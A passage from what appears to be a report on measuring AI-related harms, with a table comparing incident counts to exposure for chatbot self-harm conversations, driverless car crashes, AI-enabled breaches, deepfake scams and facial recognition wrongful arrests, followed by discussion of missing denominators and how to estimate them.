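| Chatbots and self-harm | 2.4 million, then 4 million conversations | 4 million, then 12 million conversations | Mitigating (58.6%) |
| Driverless car crashes | 537, then 1,021 | 57 million, then 187 million miles | Mitigating (91%) |
| AI-enabled breaches at large financial firms | No reliable estimate | Unknown | Unclassifiable |
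| Deepfake investment scams | Probably rising | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors | No reliable estimate | Probably rising | Unclassifiable |

Attackers do not announce failed attempts, so nobody knows how many cyberattacks or scams fail for each one that succeeds. For breaches at financial firms, even the direction of the trend depends on the figures used. Verizon's annual reports show recorded breaches at large firms falling from 117 to 50 while breaches across the whole sector rose by about 40%. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to noise and to changes in which organisations supplied data.

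Declining to estimate a failure rate is more useful when the researcher also identifies the missing figure. Only a few wrongful arrests involving facial recognition are documented each year, while seven federal agencies alone ran about 60,000 facial recognition searches over roughly five years. State and local police run most such searches, and nobody systematically counts them. If each police department published how many searches it ran and how many arrests followed from them, researchers would have a denominator. They would still need to estimate how many wrongful arrests never reached a court or a newspaper, which they could do by reviewing a random sample of the case files.
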